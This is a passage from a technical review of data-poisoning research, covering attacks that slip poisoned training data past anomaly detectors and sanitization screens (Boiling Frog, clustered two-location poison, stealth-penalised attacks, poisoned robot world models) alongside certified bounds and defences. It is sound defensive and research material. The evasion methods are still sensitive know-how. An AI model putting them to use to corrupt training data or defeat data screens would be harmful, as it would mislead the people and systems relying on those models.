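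Monitors of this kind retrain regularly because normal traffic changes. In the Abilene experiments, the monitor retrained every week on the previous week's readings, after removing those it had flagged as anomalies. An attacker can get round this filtering by starting small. The first week's chaff is too slight to flag, so it enters the training data and makes the monitor a little more tolerant. The second week's chaff can then be larger. The researchers named this strategy Boiling Frog, after the folk tale of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. Increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of going undetected. Slower schedules also worked but took many weeks. A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, says the strategy requires much less added traffic but a moderately longer campaign.

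This is the clearest case of a problem with all the early screens, which are trained on the same data they are meant to check. Retraining makes the problem worse. Each week's screen is trained on whatever the previous week's screen let through, so errors accumulate in the direction the attacker chose.

The same group's defence, ANTIDOTE, uses methods from robust statistics. It looks for the directions with the largest MAD, the median-based measure of spread, instead of the largest variance, and also sets the alarm threshold by a robust rule. According to Huang and colleagues in 2011, ANTIDOTE substantially reduced the effect of outliers and could reject poisoned data. However, this protection depends on chaff affecting only a minority of readings.

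### How far an attacker can drag the centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) determined whether there is a limit to gradual poisoning of a centroid detector. This detector accepts points within a fixed radius of its centre, an average that it updates after each accepted point. The attacker wants it to accept a target point that lies outside that radius. Kloft and Laskov proved that the best strategy is to place each poisoned point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Each such point passes the screen and moves the centre slightly, which also moves the edge.

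The number of poisoned points needed to move the detector's centre depends on whether the detector discards old data. If it starts with n points and keeps everything, i poisoned points can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. This number grows exponentially with D because each new point has less weight as the history gets longer. Nelson and Joseph had already reached this conclusion in 2006. But a detector that keeps everything also stops adapting to legitimate changes in traffic. If it keeps a fixed window of n points instead, i poisoned points move the centre by i/n radii, so the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

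| Distance to move the centre | Poisoned points needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 1,000) | Poisoned points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

It hardly matters which old point the detector drops to make room for a new one. On average, the centre moves at the same rate whether the detector discards the oldest point or a random one. Discarding the point most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the centre still moved at a steady pace, and when the data had many dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rules.

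All this assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. If only a share ν of the traffic is poisoned, clean points pull the centre back, more strongly the further it has moved. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the two effects balance when the centre has moved ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, and continuing the attack doesn't move it further. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre about 0.05 radii. The attacker needs a sixth of the traffic to make the detector accept a point 1.2 radii from the original centre, and half the traffic for a point two radii away.

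That limit assumes that the detector accepts all clean points, which becomes unrealistic once the centre has moved. The detector then rejects some clean points on the far side, which weakens the clean data's pull back towards the original centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that stops learning when its false alarms exceed a set rate, and tested their bounds on real web traffic and attacks. Both protections need information from outside the screen, because someone has to know that the attacker can't supply more than a certain share of the data, or recognise that the rejected points were clean.

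## How much harm a screened attacker can do, 2012–2018

Kloft and Laskov had worked out how far an attacker can shift a detector's centre. For a classifier, the comparable measure is how many extra mistakes an attacker can cause, which depends on how well the attacker chooses the poisoned examples. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used a rough guess about which words would do harm. From 2012, researchers instead calculated which examples would do harm.

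### Computing the most harmful example

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a common type of classifier. In its simplest form, a support vector machine multiplies each feature of an input x by a learned weight and adds up the results. This sum, written ⟨θ, x⟩, is positive for one class (y = +1) and negative for the other (y = −1). Training keeps the average hinge loss low:

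ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

The loss is 0 for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and 1 for an example exactly on it. On the wrong side, the loss grows without limit as the example gets farther from the boundary.

The attack starts from a real training example with its label flipped. The attacker calculates how a small change to the example would affect the classifier's loss on separate validation data, makes the change that raises the loss most, retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. This procedure, called gradient ascent, works because moving one training example slightly usually changes a support vector machine smoothly, so the attacker can predict the effect of each step.

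Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images. In their example runs, adding one image computed by the attack raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than a flipped label did on its own. The assumptions favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and could choose the image's label. A spammer can't choose the label when a filter's users label the emails.

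For a linear classifier, moving the poisoned example further from the training data increased the loss without limit, so the researchers had to set a maximum distance.

### Removing computed poison with trusted examples

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) argued that an attacker who cares only about damage will place poisoned points far from the genuine data. A screen can exploit that distance. In a two-dimensional illustration, they confined the poisoned point to a square, and the best position for the attacker was on the edge.

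The defender first checks some of the data by hand, then splits these trusted examples by label and fits an outlier detector to each class. The defender sets a threshold for each class that nearly all its trusted examples pass, such as the 99th percentile of their scores, and discards any new example that scores above it. The attacker can't influence what counts as normal, and the defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

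The table shows average error rates with poison equal to 20% of the clean data. Each example's score was its distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted examples.

| Data and attack | Error without poison | Error with poison, no screen | Error with poison and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, computed poison | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7, computed poison | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
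| Spam emails, flipped labels | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The screen prevented nearly all the damage from computed poison on the spam emails and most of it on the digits, where the error rate was still almost twice what it had been without poison. Flipping labels did less damage than computed poison to an unprotected spam filter but more to a screened one, because a real email with the wrong label lies closer to genuine emails than computed poison does. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) add in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a cautious attacker can make up for milder poison by using more of it.

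The experiments gave the defender as many trusted examples as clean training examples, 200 of each for spam and 800 of each for digits. A defender with that many trusted, labelled examples could train on them alone. This should give roughly the error rates in the first column, which are lower than those the screen achieved. The method is worth using only if it works with far fewer trusted examples. That is plausible, since the score compares each example with just 20 of them, but these results don't show it.

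Results like these fitted the belief that harmful poison has to stand out. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, had already stated this belief. The experiments support a narrower claim, that a screen can find poison computed without regard to it. They provide little evidence about an attacker who takes the screen into account.

### The game and the two screens

Testing a screen against one attack after another can't rule out a better attack that nobody has tried. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a limit that holds for every attack on a given screen. They described the situation as a game:

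1. Someone collects n clean examples.
2. The attacker sees them and adds εn poisoned examples, without changing the clean ones.
3. The defender discards everything outside a permitted region F and trains on what remains. The attacker wants the resulting model to have a high loss on new data, and the defender wants a low one.

Poison outside F has no effect on training, so the attacker should place all εn examples inside it. The remaining question is how much harm those examples can do.

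Steinhardt's group defined the permitted region with two screens. The sphere screen is the centroid screen, with a radius r_y around each class centre μ_y as its threshold:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab screen looks only at the line that joins the two class centres, and limits how far an example may lie from its own centre along that line:

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋ᵧ⟩| ≤ s_y,

where μ₋ᵧ is the centre of the other class. The second screen covers a gap in the first. Suppose the centres of spam and legitimate mail are 4 units apart and the radius is 10. The sphere then permits an email labelled spam that lies 6 units beyond the centre of legitimate mail. A slab with a tight threshold removes it. The defender applies both screens, so F is the region where they overlap.

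### The worst-case bound

C(θ) is the average loss of a model θ on the clean training data, and θ̂ is the defender's final model. The argument has four steps.

1. The loss of θ̂ on new data is about C(θ̂). This is the first assumption: the dataset must be large enough, and the model constrained enough, that it performs about equally well on new data and on the clean data it learned from.
2. Losses are never negative, so C(θ̂) is at most C(θ̂) plus the total loss of θ̂ on the poison divided by n.
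3. Training minimises exactly this sum, provided that the clean examples the screen discards would have made little difference. This is the second assumption. It follows that θ̂ does at least as well on the sum as any other model θ.
4. For any such θ, each of the εn poisoned examples has a loss no greater than the largest loss possible inside F. Together they add at most ε times that maximum.

The result is

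loss on new data ≲ C(θ) + ε × max ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in F.

The inequality holds for every θ, so the defender can use whichever model makes the right-hand side smallest. In effect, a model that ignores the poison is always available, and training yields a different one only if it does at least as well on the clean and poisoned data combined. So the poison can't do more harm than ignoring it would.

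As an invented example, if the clean loss is 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14 when the largest permitted loss is 3, and 0.65 when it is 20. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. The first screen therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 14%, while the second guarantees at most 65%, which is useless for a choice between two classes.

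The bound covers poison that passes the screen, so it doesn't depend on a detection rate. The screen helps by limiting how harmful such poison can be. Because the bound is on the model's loss, which can be much higher than its error rate, Paudice and colleagues objected that it may be quite loose as a bound on classification error.

### One procedure for the bound and the attack

To find the model with the lowest bound, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate two steps:

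1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model. Putting that loss into the formula gives a valid bound.
2. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data plus ε times its loss on that example.

After εn rounds, the lowest bound found is the certificate. The εn examples collected also form an attack that stays within the poison budget and passes the screen.

The worst possible loss on the combined data must lie between the actual loss from training on this attack and the certificate. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the gap between these two values is at most the procedure's average regret. Regret is the changing model's extra loss compared with the best single model chosen in hindsight. Average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. A small gap shows that the attack is close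 to the best possible by this measure and that the bound on the combined loss is close to the true worst case.

The procedure needs the clean data, which a defender under attack can't separate from the poisoned examples. Steinhardt's group therefore intended it for comparing screens on known datasets at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. The bound also fails for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. For larger problems, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead computes limits on what training can produce when an attacker manipulates part of the data.

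### What the screens guaranteed

In the first experiments, the defender knew the true class centres, which the poison could not move. The thresholds were at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each screen would reject 30% of the clean examples. Such strict thresholds make the assumption that losing those examples hardly matters somewhat less plausible.

Poisoning did little damage on two image datasets, one of 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and the other of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a trained network. With 30% poison, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error rate above 4% on either dataset. The certificates, which also cover untried attacks, were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. The attack from the new procedure did more damage than gradient ascent or label flipping. On the digits, it placed most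 of its poison at almost a single point on the edge of the permitted region.

Text was much easier to attack. In a test of sorting 25,000 film reviews into positive and negative, adding 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. All the poisoned reviews passed both screens, even though the defender knew the true centres. The worst case may be higher still. The bound for text was far above what the attack achieved, because the bound allows fractions of a word while an actual attack has to use whole words.

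### What makes a dataset defensible

The formula explains much of the difference between the datasets. Within the sphere, the point with the highest loss lies at the edge, in the direction that the model considers most wrong for its label. Its loss is

1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖.

The middle term measures how far the class centre lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it lowers the loss. The last term is what the attacker gains from the permitted radius. In the invented example, if the middle term is 2, the largest possible loss is 3 when the last term is 4 and 20 when it is 21. Well-separated classes help the defender because their centres lie further from the boundary and because the model can separate them with smaller weights, which reduces ‖θ‖.

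Irrelevant features help the attacker by enlarging the sphere needed to keep the clean data. If every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a clean example typically lies about 10 units from its centre with 100 features and about 300 units with 90,000. A clean example's distance is spread over all the features, but an attacker can place a poisoned example nearly 300 units away in a single harmful direction. The slab limits this only along the line between the centres.

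The film reviews used 89,527 distinct words, most of which reveal little about whether the reviewer liked the film. The centres of the two classes were also close together. Each digit image had only 784 pixels, and the class centres were well separated.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, derived a bound of the same form and tested the explanation on more datasets. They added 3% poison, trained support vector machines without a screen, and recorded the strongest of several attacks. They also compared the distance between the classes, in the direction the classifier uses, with the spread within each class and the width of the region open to the attacker.

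| Dataset | Error without poison | Added error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron spam without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

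Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how well a classifier resists poisoning. The census classifier makes many mistakes, but poisoning adds few more, while the second Enron filter is almost perfect on clean data but loses accuracy when attacked. Suya and colleagues stress that their measures correlate with vulnerability and may not cause it. For the census data, the pattern for added error appears only when the measures exclude examples the classifier already gets wrong.

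Applying the sphere and slab screens to the Enron emails raised the ratio of class separation to the width of the region open to the attacker from 0.01 to 0.11, but reduced the error rate under attack only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The ratio rose because screening narrowed that region, while the classes remained as poorly separated as before.

### When the poison helps define normal

A real defender has to estimate the class centres, usually from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with estimated centres. With 30% poison, the error rate reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs, compared with at most 4% when the defender knew the true centres.

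The attack worked by moving the estimated centre of a class. If the two classes are equally large and the attacker adds all the poison to one of them at a single point, then with ε = 30%, poison makes up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class, and its estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison. This turns the line between the two centres and the slab with it, so poison that the original slab would have rejected passes.

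With ε = 3%, the centre moves only 5.7% of the way. Accordingly, the digits remained safe up to 5% poison, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12. Koh and colleagues later described the 30% setting as less realistic, and designed attacks that pass the screens with no more than 3% poison. Another response is to estimate the centres so that poison can't move them far. Theorists in robust statistics were developing ways to do this with guarantees in many dimensions.

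Trusted examples also solve the problem, as long as they are clean. Paudice and colleagues warned that an attacker could otherwise poison the detector too. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how little poison this takes, using five defences that rely on a trusted set. One defence, which detects images that carry a backdoor trigger, found 99.95% of the poison when given 100 clean reference images. When one of those 100 was poisoned, it found 3.1%, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half the images at random.

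Checking the reference set by hand may not prevent this. People in the study were good at noticing wrong labels, though they missed some. They did little better than chance at spotting images that an attacker had altered slightly but left correctly labeled.

*SAGE* (2026) reports that screens that don't use trusted data tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by describing each class as a set of clusters. The method reassigns or removes a cluster when doing so describes the whole dataset better, after a penalty for complexity. A group of mislabelled examples often fits another class better than its own, so the method can find the group without a clean reference. It was designed for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

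## Attacks designed to pass the screen, from 2018

In the 2017 experiments, an attacker who knew the screens could badly damage the image classifiers, but only by adding 30% poison. In 2018, the same three researchers, Koh and colleagues, studied an attacker who adds at most 3% poison, and they published a journal version in 2022. The defender may use any of five detectors, more than in 2017, so a single set of poisoned examples has to pass all of them.

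### Five detectors, two kinds of weakness

Each detector gives every example (x, y) an anomaly score, and the defender discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The first two detectors are the sphere and slab screens from 2017.

| Detector | Anomaly score | Can a small cluster of poison lower its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Class centre | distance from x to the centre of its class, ‖x − μ_y‖ | hardly |
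| Slab | the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres | hardly |
| Training loss | loss on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data, poison included | yes |
| Main subspace | distance from x to the flat space spanned by the few directions that account for 95% of the data's total squared size | yes |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | yes |

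The attack relies on the distinction in the last column, although Koh and colleagues call it a rough intuition. Adding 3% poisoned data barely moves a class centre, but adding a few similar examples together can greatly change the other three scores.

Suppose a screen scores each email by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and a clean email typically scores 8. A single poisoned email 30 units from any clean email would stand out. But if the attacker sends ten such emails, all within 1 unit of one another, each scores at most 1 and looks more typical than the clean ones. This is the same masking that caused problems in regression, except that the attacker produces it deliberately.

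Clustering the poisoned examples also works against the other two sensitive detectors. Fitting one isolated bad example barely reduces a model's total training loss, but if a hundred sit in nearly the same place, fitting one fits them all, so training lowers the loss on each of them. A large enough cluster can also become one of the main directions in the data, which shifts the subspace towards it.

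Clustering does not get poison past the two stable detectors, so the attacker treats them as constraints. The attacker then looks for the poison that maximises the trained model's loss on test data while keeping every poisoned example inside F, the region the detectors accept. Because the centres barely move, the attacker can compute F from the clean data and leave it fixed. Recomputing F as the poison changed raised a spam filter's error rate by only a few percentage points.

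### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned examples does not weaken the attack on simple classifiers. It could have done so, since examples spread around the permitted region might have changed the model in ways more useful to the attacker.

The theorem assumes that the defender discards everything outside a fixed region F and then trains a two-class linear classifier, either a support vector machine or logistic regression. It also assumes that the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Under these assumptions, if the attacker can produce a model with some number of poisoned examples in F, the attacker can produce the same model with at most that many examples placed at only two locations, one for each label.

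The proof uses the fact that training stops when the examples' gradients add up to zero. An example's gradient is the direction and strength with which it pushes on the model's weights. The poison therefore affects the final model only through the sum of its gradients, and any other poison with the same sum produces the same model.

For a support vector machine, an example with a positive loss has the gradient −yx, and an example with no loss has a gradient of zero. If three poisoned examples with label +1, at (1, 5), (3, 5) and (5, 2), all have a positive loss, their gradients add up to −(9, 12). Three copies of their average, (3, 4), give the same sum. The average lies in F because F is convex, and it has a positive loss because the three original examples do. The attacker can merge the examples with the other label in the same way.

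In logistic regression, examples affect the model by different amounts, so the proof uses a weighted average and shows that this requires no extra copies. An attack on a support vector machine with k classes needs to place poisoned examples at up to k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for ten digits.

The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly in practice. It allows fractional copies, which a real dataset can't contain. The permitted region also shifts a little when the attacker merges the poison, usually in the attacker's favour because merged poison looks more normal. The region is convex for four of the five detectors. The exception is the nearest-neighbour detector, but a tight cluster passes it anyway.

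### Three shortcuts for finding the poison

Choosing even two locations is hard, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to evaluate every possible placement. Each of the three attacks avoids this in a different way.

The influence attack uses gradient ascent, like the 2012 attack on support vector machines, and uses the influence formula from regression to estimate how the model would respond. After each step, it moves any example outside the permitted set F to the nearest point inside it. The attack is slow and can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

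The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts with the model the attacker wants training to produce. This model, called the decoy, does badly on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy, so that training ends up there. The attacker can also use the decoy to estimate the poison's loss after training and keep that loss below the loss detector's threshold.

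The min-max attack replaces the loss on test data with the loss on the training data, so the 2017 procedure for computing the worst-case bound can be used to solve the problem. The attack adds a requirement that the poison have a low loss under a decoy. Without this requirement, the procedure picks examples that the model never learns to fit, and the loss detector removes them.

The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach a 17% error rate on the Enron spam data, the min-max attack took 28 minutes, and the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

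### Results

The researchers ran each detector separately on the poisoned data. The table gives the lowest error rate across them, which is the attack's result against the most effective detector.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% | – | – |
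| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | almost no change | – | – |
| All ten digits | 7.5% | – | – | 13.7% |

For the spam filter, 3% poison means about 124 emails. With about 41, the influence attack already raised the error rate to 13%.

Poison can cause errors far larger than its share of the training data because of the loss function. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard, so classifiers minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss, under which one badly misclassified example can outweigh many clean ones. If training minimised the number of mistakes instead, 3% poison could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data, since a model that ignored the poison would get at most the poisoned examples wrong in addition to its usual mistakes.

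Earlier attacks did much worse against the same detectors. Koh and colleagues improved the usual gradient attack by moving its poisoned points back into the permitted region, but it still could not raise the spam error above 10%. The 2017 procedure, also improved, reached 10.0% against the loss detector. Flipping the labels of real emails added only 2 percentage points, even against the class-centre detector alone. The researchers' claim that no existing attack got past the screens is fair as a comparison, although a 10% error rate is more than three times the spam filter's rate before poisoning.

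The detectors also differed in how much they limited the new attacks. The class-centre detector was essential, because it limits how far the poison can lie from the class centre. The slab mattered most for images. With 1% poison, the error rate on images of dogs and fish was 8% without the slab and 5% with it. The loss detector lowered the spam error rate by a few percentage points, partly by accident, because rounding the attack's word counts up to whole numbers can give an email a high loss. The nearest-neighbour and subspace detectors contributed almost nothing.

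### When stronger regularization helps the attacker

Stronger regularization generally raised the spam filter's error rate in attacks against the class-centre detector, even though regularization seems a natural defence against poison. It penalizes large weights, which limits how far any single example can pull a model. Koh and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold while the attacker kept designing poison for the middle setting.

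The likely reason is that a heavily regularized model cannot fit both the clean data and the poison well. A more flexible model can fit the poison and still classify clean emails correctly. This also suggests that the attacks do not depend on overfitting, where a model memorizes quirks of its training data.

Weakening regularization isn't a dependable defence either. At the weakest setting, the error rate from the influence attack fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still produced 22%. Stronger regularization often made the loss detector more effective, because some of the poison no longer fitted the model as the attacker had planned.

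### How far the conclusion reaches

Koh and colleagues conclude that "simple data sanitization defenses fail". Their results support this for linear models trained on two text datasets. The classifier for the digits 1 and 7 withstood the attacks, as the 2017 bound had predicted.

The attacker in these experiments also knew all the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test examples. Assuming the attacker knows the test examples is reasonable for a targeted attack but generous for an attack on general accuracy. Koh and colleagues did not vary how much the attacker knew about the data, but they did test what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or made only a single pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector greatly reduced the damage.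 An attacker can place poison at an acceptable distance from a class centre without knowing the model, but predicting the poison's loss requires knowing the model quite well.

The results also do not carry over directly to neural networks. Training a linear classifier leads to one best solution, which the attacker can calculate, but poison that works on a neural network trained from one random start may fail when the network is trained from another.

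The poison could also be obvious to a human reader. A poisoned email is a list of word counts, and there may be no grammatical text with those counts. But these screens are for datasets too large for people to read.

Removing duplicates is an obvious defense against an attack that uses only two locations. Koh and colleagues answer that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, but this can be difficult. Rounding word counts to whole numbers has the same effect as noise, and with thousands of different words it scattered the poisoned emails too widely. The researchers repeated each rounded email two or three times to keep the cluster tight. Removing exact duplicates would have eliminated at least half of that poison, so an attacker who expected this would have needed a looser, more visible cluster. None of the five detectors treats crowding as suspicious, but a defender who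 tested for groups might easily find over a hundred emails packed more tightly than any clean ones.

Later authors sometimes overstated the result. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, cite it as showing that attackers can easily bypass a broad range of screens. They suggest that their own attacks could use the same techniques, but they did not test this. Their attacks were on neural networks, which neither the two-location theorem nor the 2018 experiments cover.

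### Running several detectors together

Running all five detectors and discarding anything that any of them flags would probably help less than it seems, because poison that passes each detector separately also passes the combination. The attacks are already designed to evade several detectors at once. The influence attack keeps its poison inside both the sphere and the slab, the KKT attack adds a limit on loss, and both rely on clustering to pass the remaining detectors.

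Combining the detectors would still catch more poisoned emails, because rounding pushes some over one threshold and some over another, and a combined screen removes both groups. The error rate would then probably be somewhat below the lowest rate for a single detector.

Running more detectors also discards more clean data. If five detectors each flag 5% of a class and never flag the same example, the defender loses 25% of it. Detectors often flag the same examples, so the actual loss falls between 5% and 25%. To keep the total at 5% even with no overlap, each detector could flag only about 1%, which would loosen the limits each one places on the attacker. A defender can get part of the benefit with less loss by running one detector and keeping the choice secret, because an attacker who has to prepare for all five must stay within the limits of all five.

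### Attacks that put a price on being noticed

Hard constraints suit an attacker who knows the possible detectors and their thresholds. Otherwise, the attacker can subtract a penalty for conspicuous poison from the attack's objective. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote this objective as

W − φΛ(x),

where W is the damage, Λ(x) measures how much the poisoned example x looks like an outlier, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about that.

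The new attack adapts an existing one against LASSO, a regression method that also selects which input features to use. The existing attack moved its poison to the edge of an allowed region, which the attacker set arbitrarily. If the edge lay far outside the real data, a very simple outlier detector could catch the poison, and if it lay well inside, the attack had little effect. The new attack instead penalises poison for its distance from real data. In the main version, the penalty is zero within a chosen distance of a real example and infinite beyond it, so the real data determine how far the attack can go. A smoother penalty, based on the distance to a particular neighbour, tended to leave the attacker's search stuck at poor solutions.

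Paudice and colleagues, who had found the same trade-off from the defender's side, also called that year for attack designs that account for detectability.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues applied the idea to regression in 2026. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and weighs damage against a general measure of detection risk. The poisoned examples got past several published defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Many of these defences also require the user to know the fraction of poisoned examples in advance.

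Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses milder poison can make up for it by adding more, sometimes with little extra effort. Training data for industrial models often comes from networked sensors made by a few suppliers, and an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many others of the same kind. Their defence, BayesClean, fits a regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects examples according to where they fall within that uncertainty. It improves on earlier defences when the poisoned examples are stealthy and numerous.

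An attack can be stealthy only with respect to a particular check. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) ranks attacks by the simplest statistic that reveals them. The crudest attacks change the number of examples, and the next level changes how often a single feature appears. The paper's own attack keeps both of these the same but changes how often two features appear together. In a set of portraits, for instance, glasses and hats could each be as common as before but appear together more often. A defender can look for this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and the 5,116 words in the Enron data form about 13 million pairs.

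### Poisoned world models

The clearest measurements of how much stealth weakens an attack come from robotics simulations. A world model predicts what will happen next if a robot takes a certain action, and the robot plans by trying out actions in the model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studied an attacker who tampers with the recordings used to update such a model. In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the original model and could change the recorded outcome in up to 500 of 5,000 steps.

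As in the KKT attack, the attacker first picks a bad model to aim for, one that leads the robot to plan poorly while staying close to the real physics. The attacker then alters the recordings so that training moves towards it, by minimising

(1 − α) × misdirection + α × conspicuousness.

Misdirection measures how far the training update points away from the bad model. Conspicuousness measures how much the size of each alteration differs from the clean model's ordinary prediction error. A larger α therefore makes the poison look more like the clean model's ordinary errors.

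The researchers tested detection by comparing each recorded outcome with the clean model's prediction, then scoring each recording by the sum of its unusually large errors. They compared 50 poisoned recordings with 50 clean ones from a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The table includes the AUC, the chance that a random poisoned recording scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

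| Weight on stealth (α) | AUC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |

At the two stealthier settings, the detector flagged four poisoned recordings and three clean ones, which is hardly better than chance.

The attack was still harmful at α = 0.9, but often only moderately. The robot's average score on the pushing task fell from 1,784 to 1,641, or 8%. Across twelve tasks, two of them with α = 0.99, the drop ranged from 4% to 25%. Lower values of α generally did more damage. A simulated humanoid learning to walk scored about 870 without poisoning, 521 in an experiment with α = 0.9, and 775 in a separate one with α = 0.99. The detector did equally badly at both settings, so raising α to 0.99 did not help the attacker evade it.

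How much damage an attacker gives up for stealth also depends on how well the attack is designed. On the pushing task, a simpler attack that altered each outcome separately reduced the score to 1,666, with prediction errors in the data averaging 9.8%. The two-stage attack reduced the score further, with errors averaging 8.1%, almost the same as the 8.0% in clean data. However, careful targeting did not always do more damage at this level of stealth. When Hu and colleagues replaced the chosen bad model with a randomly distorted one and kept the rest of the procedure, the score on the pushing task fell to 1,476, lower than with the optimised target.

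They also tried a defence that repeatedly discards the steps with the largest prediction errors during training. On the humanoid task, this made the attack more damaging, and the average score fell from 521 to 183, although results varied widely between trials. The researchers suspect that the defence was discarding clean steps and keeping poisoned ones. They did not test an attacker-aware defence. The poison was easier to notice after training. On the pushing task, the finished model's prediction error was about twice the clean model's, so a defender monitoring the robot could have noticed a problem, but only once the robot was already acting on the poisoned model.

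## Typical points and atypical groups in high dimensions, 2016–2021

All five detectors that Koh and colleagues defeated in 2018 are pointwise tests, which score each example separately. A group test measures statistics of many examples together, such as their average or spread. The difference matters most when data have thousands of features. Researchers studying image models found that even a normal example is then hard to define. Researchers in robust statistics found that a group test can limit the harm from poison when no single poisoned example looks unusual.

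### Why the most probable example is atypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sequences and only one that is all heads, so the number of heads is nearly always close to 75.

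Information theory describes this with entropy. The surprise of an outcome x is −log p(x), where p(x) is its probability or, for continuous data, its density. The entropy H is the average surprise. A sequence x₁, …, x_N belongs to the typical set if its average surprise is within a small tolerance t of the entropy:

|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H| ≤ t.

For long sequences, almost all the probability lies in the typical set, even though this set may contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and leave out the most probable one.

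The features of a single example can play the part of the sequence. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, every feature varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the formula reduces to

−log p(x) − H = ½(‖x‖² − d).

A typical example therefore lies about √d from the centre. With 10,000 features, that distance is 100, and about 99.5% of samples fall between 98 and 102. Density is highest at the centre, where it is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the density at distance 100. Density falls with distance, but the available volume grows as the 9,999th power of the distance, and the two effects balance near 100. The surprise at the centre is 5,000 below the entropy, while a sample's surprise usually differs from the entropy by only about 70.

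A centroid screen would give an example at the exact centre the best possible score, although no clean example lies anywhere near it.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

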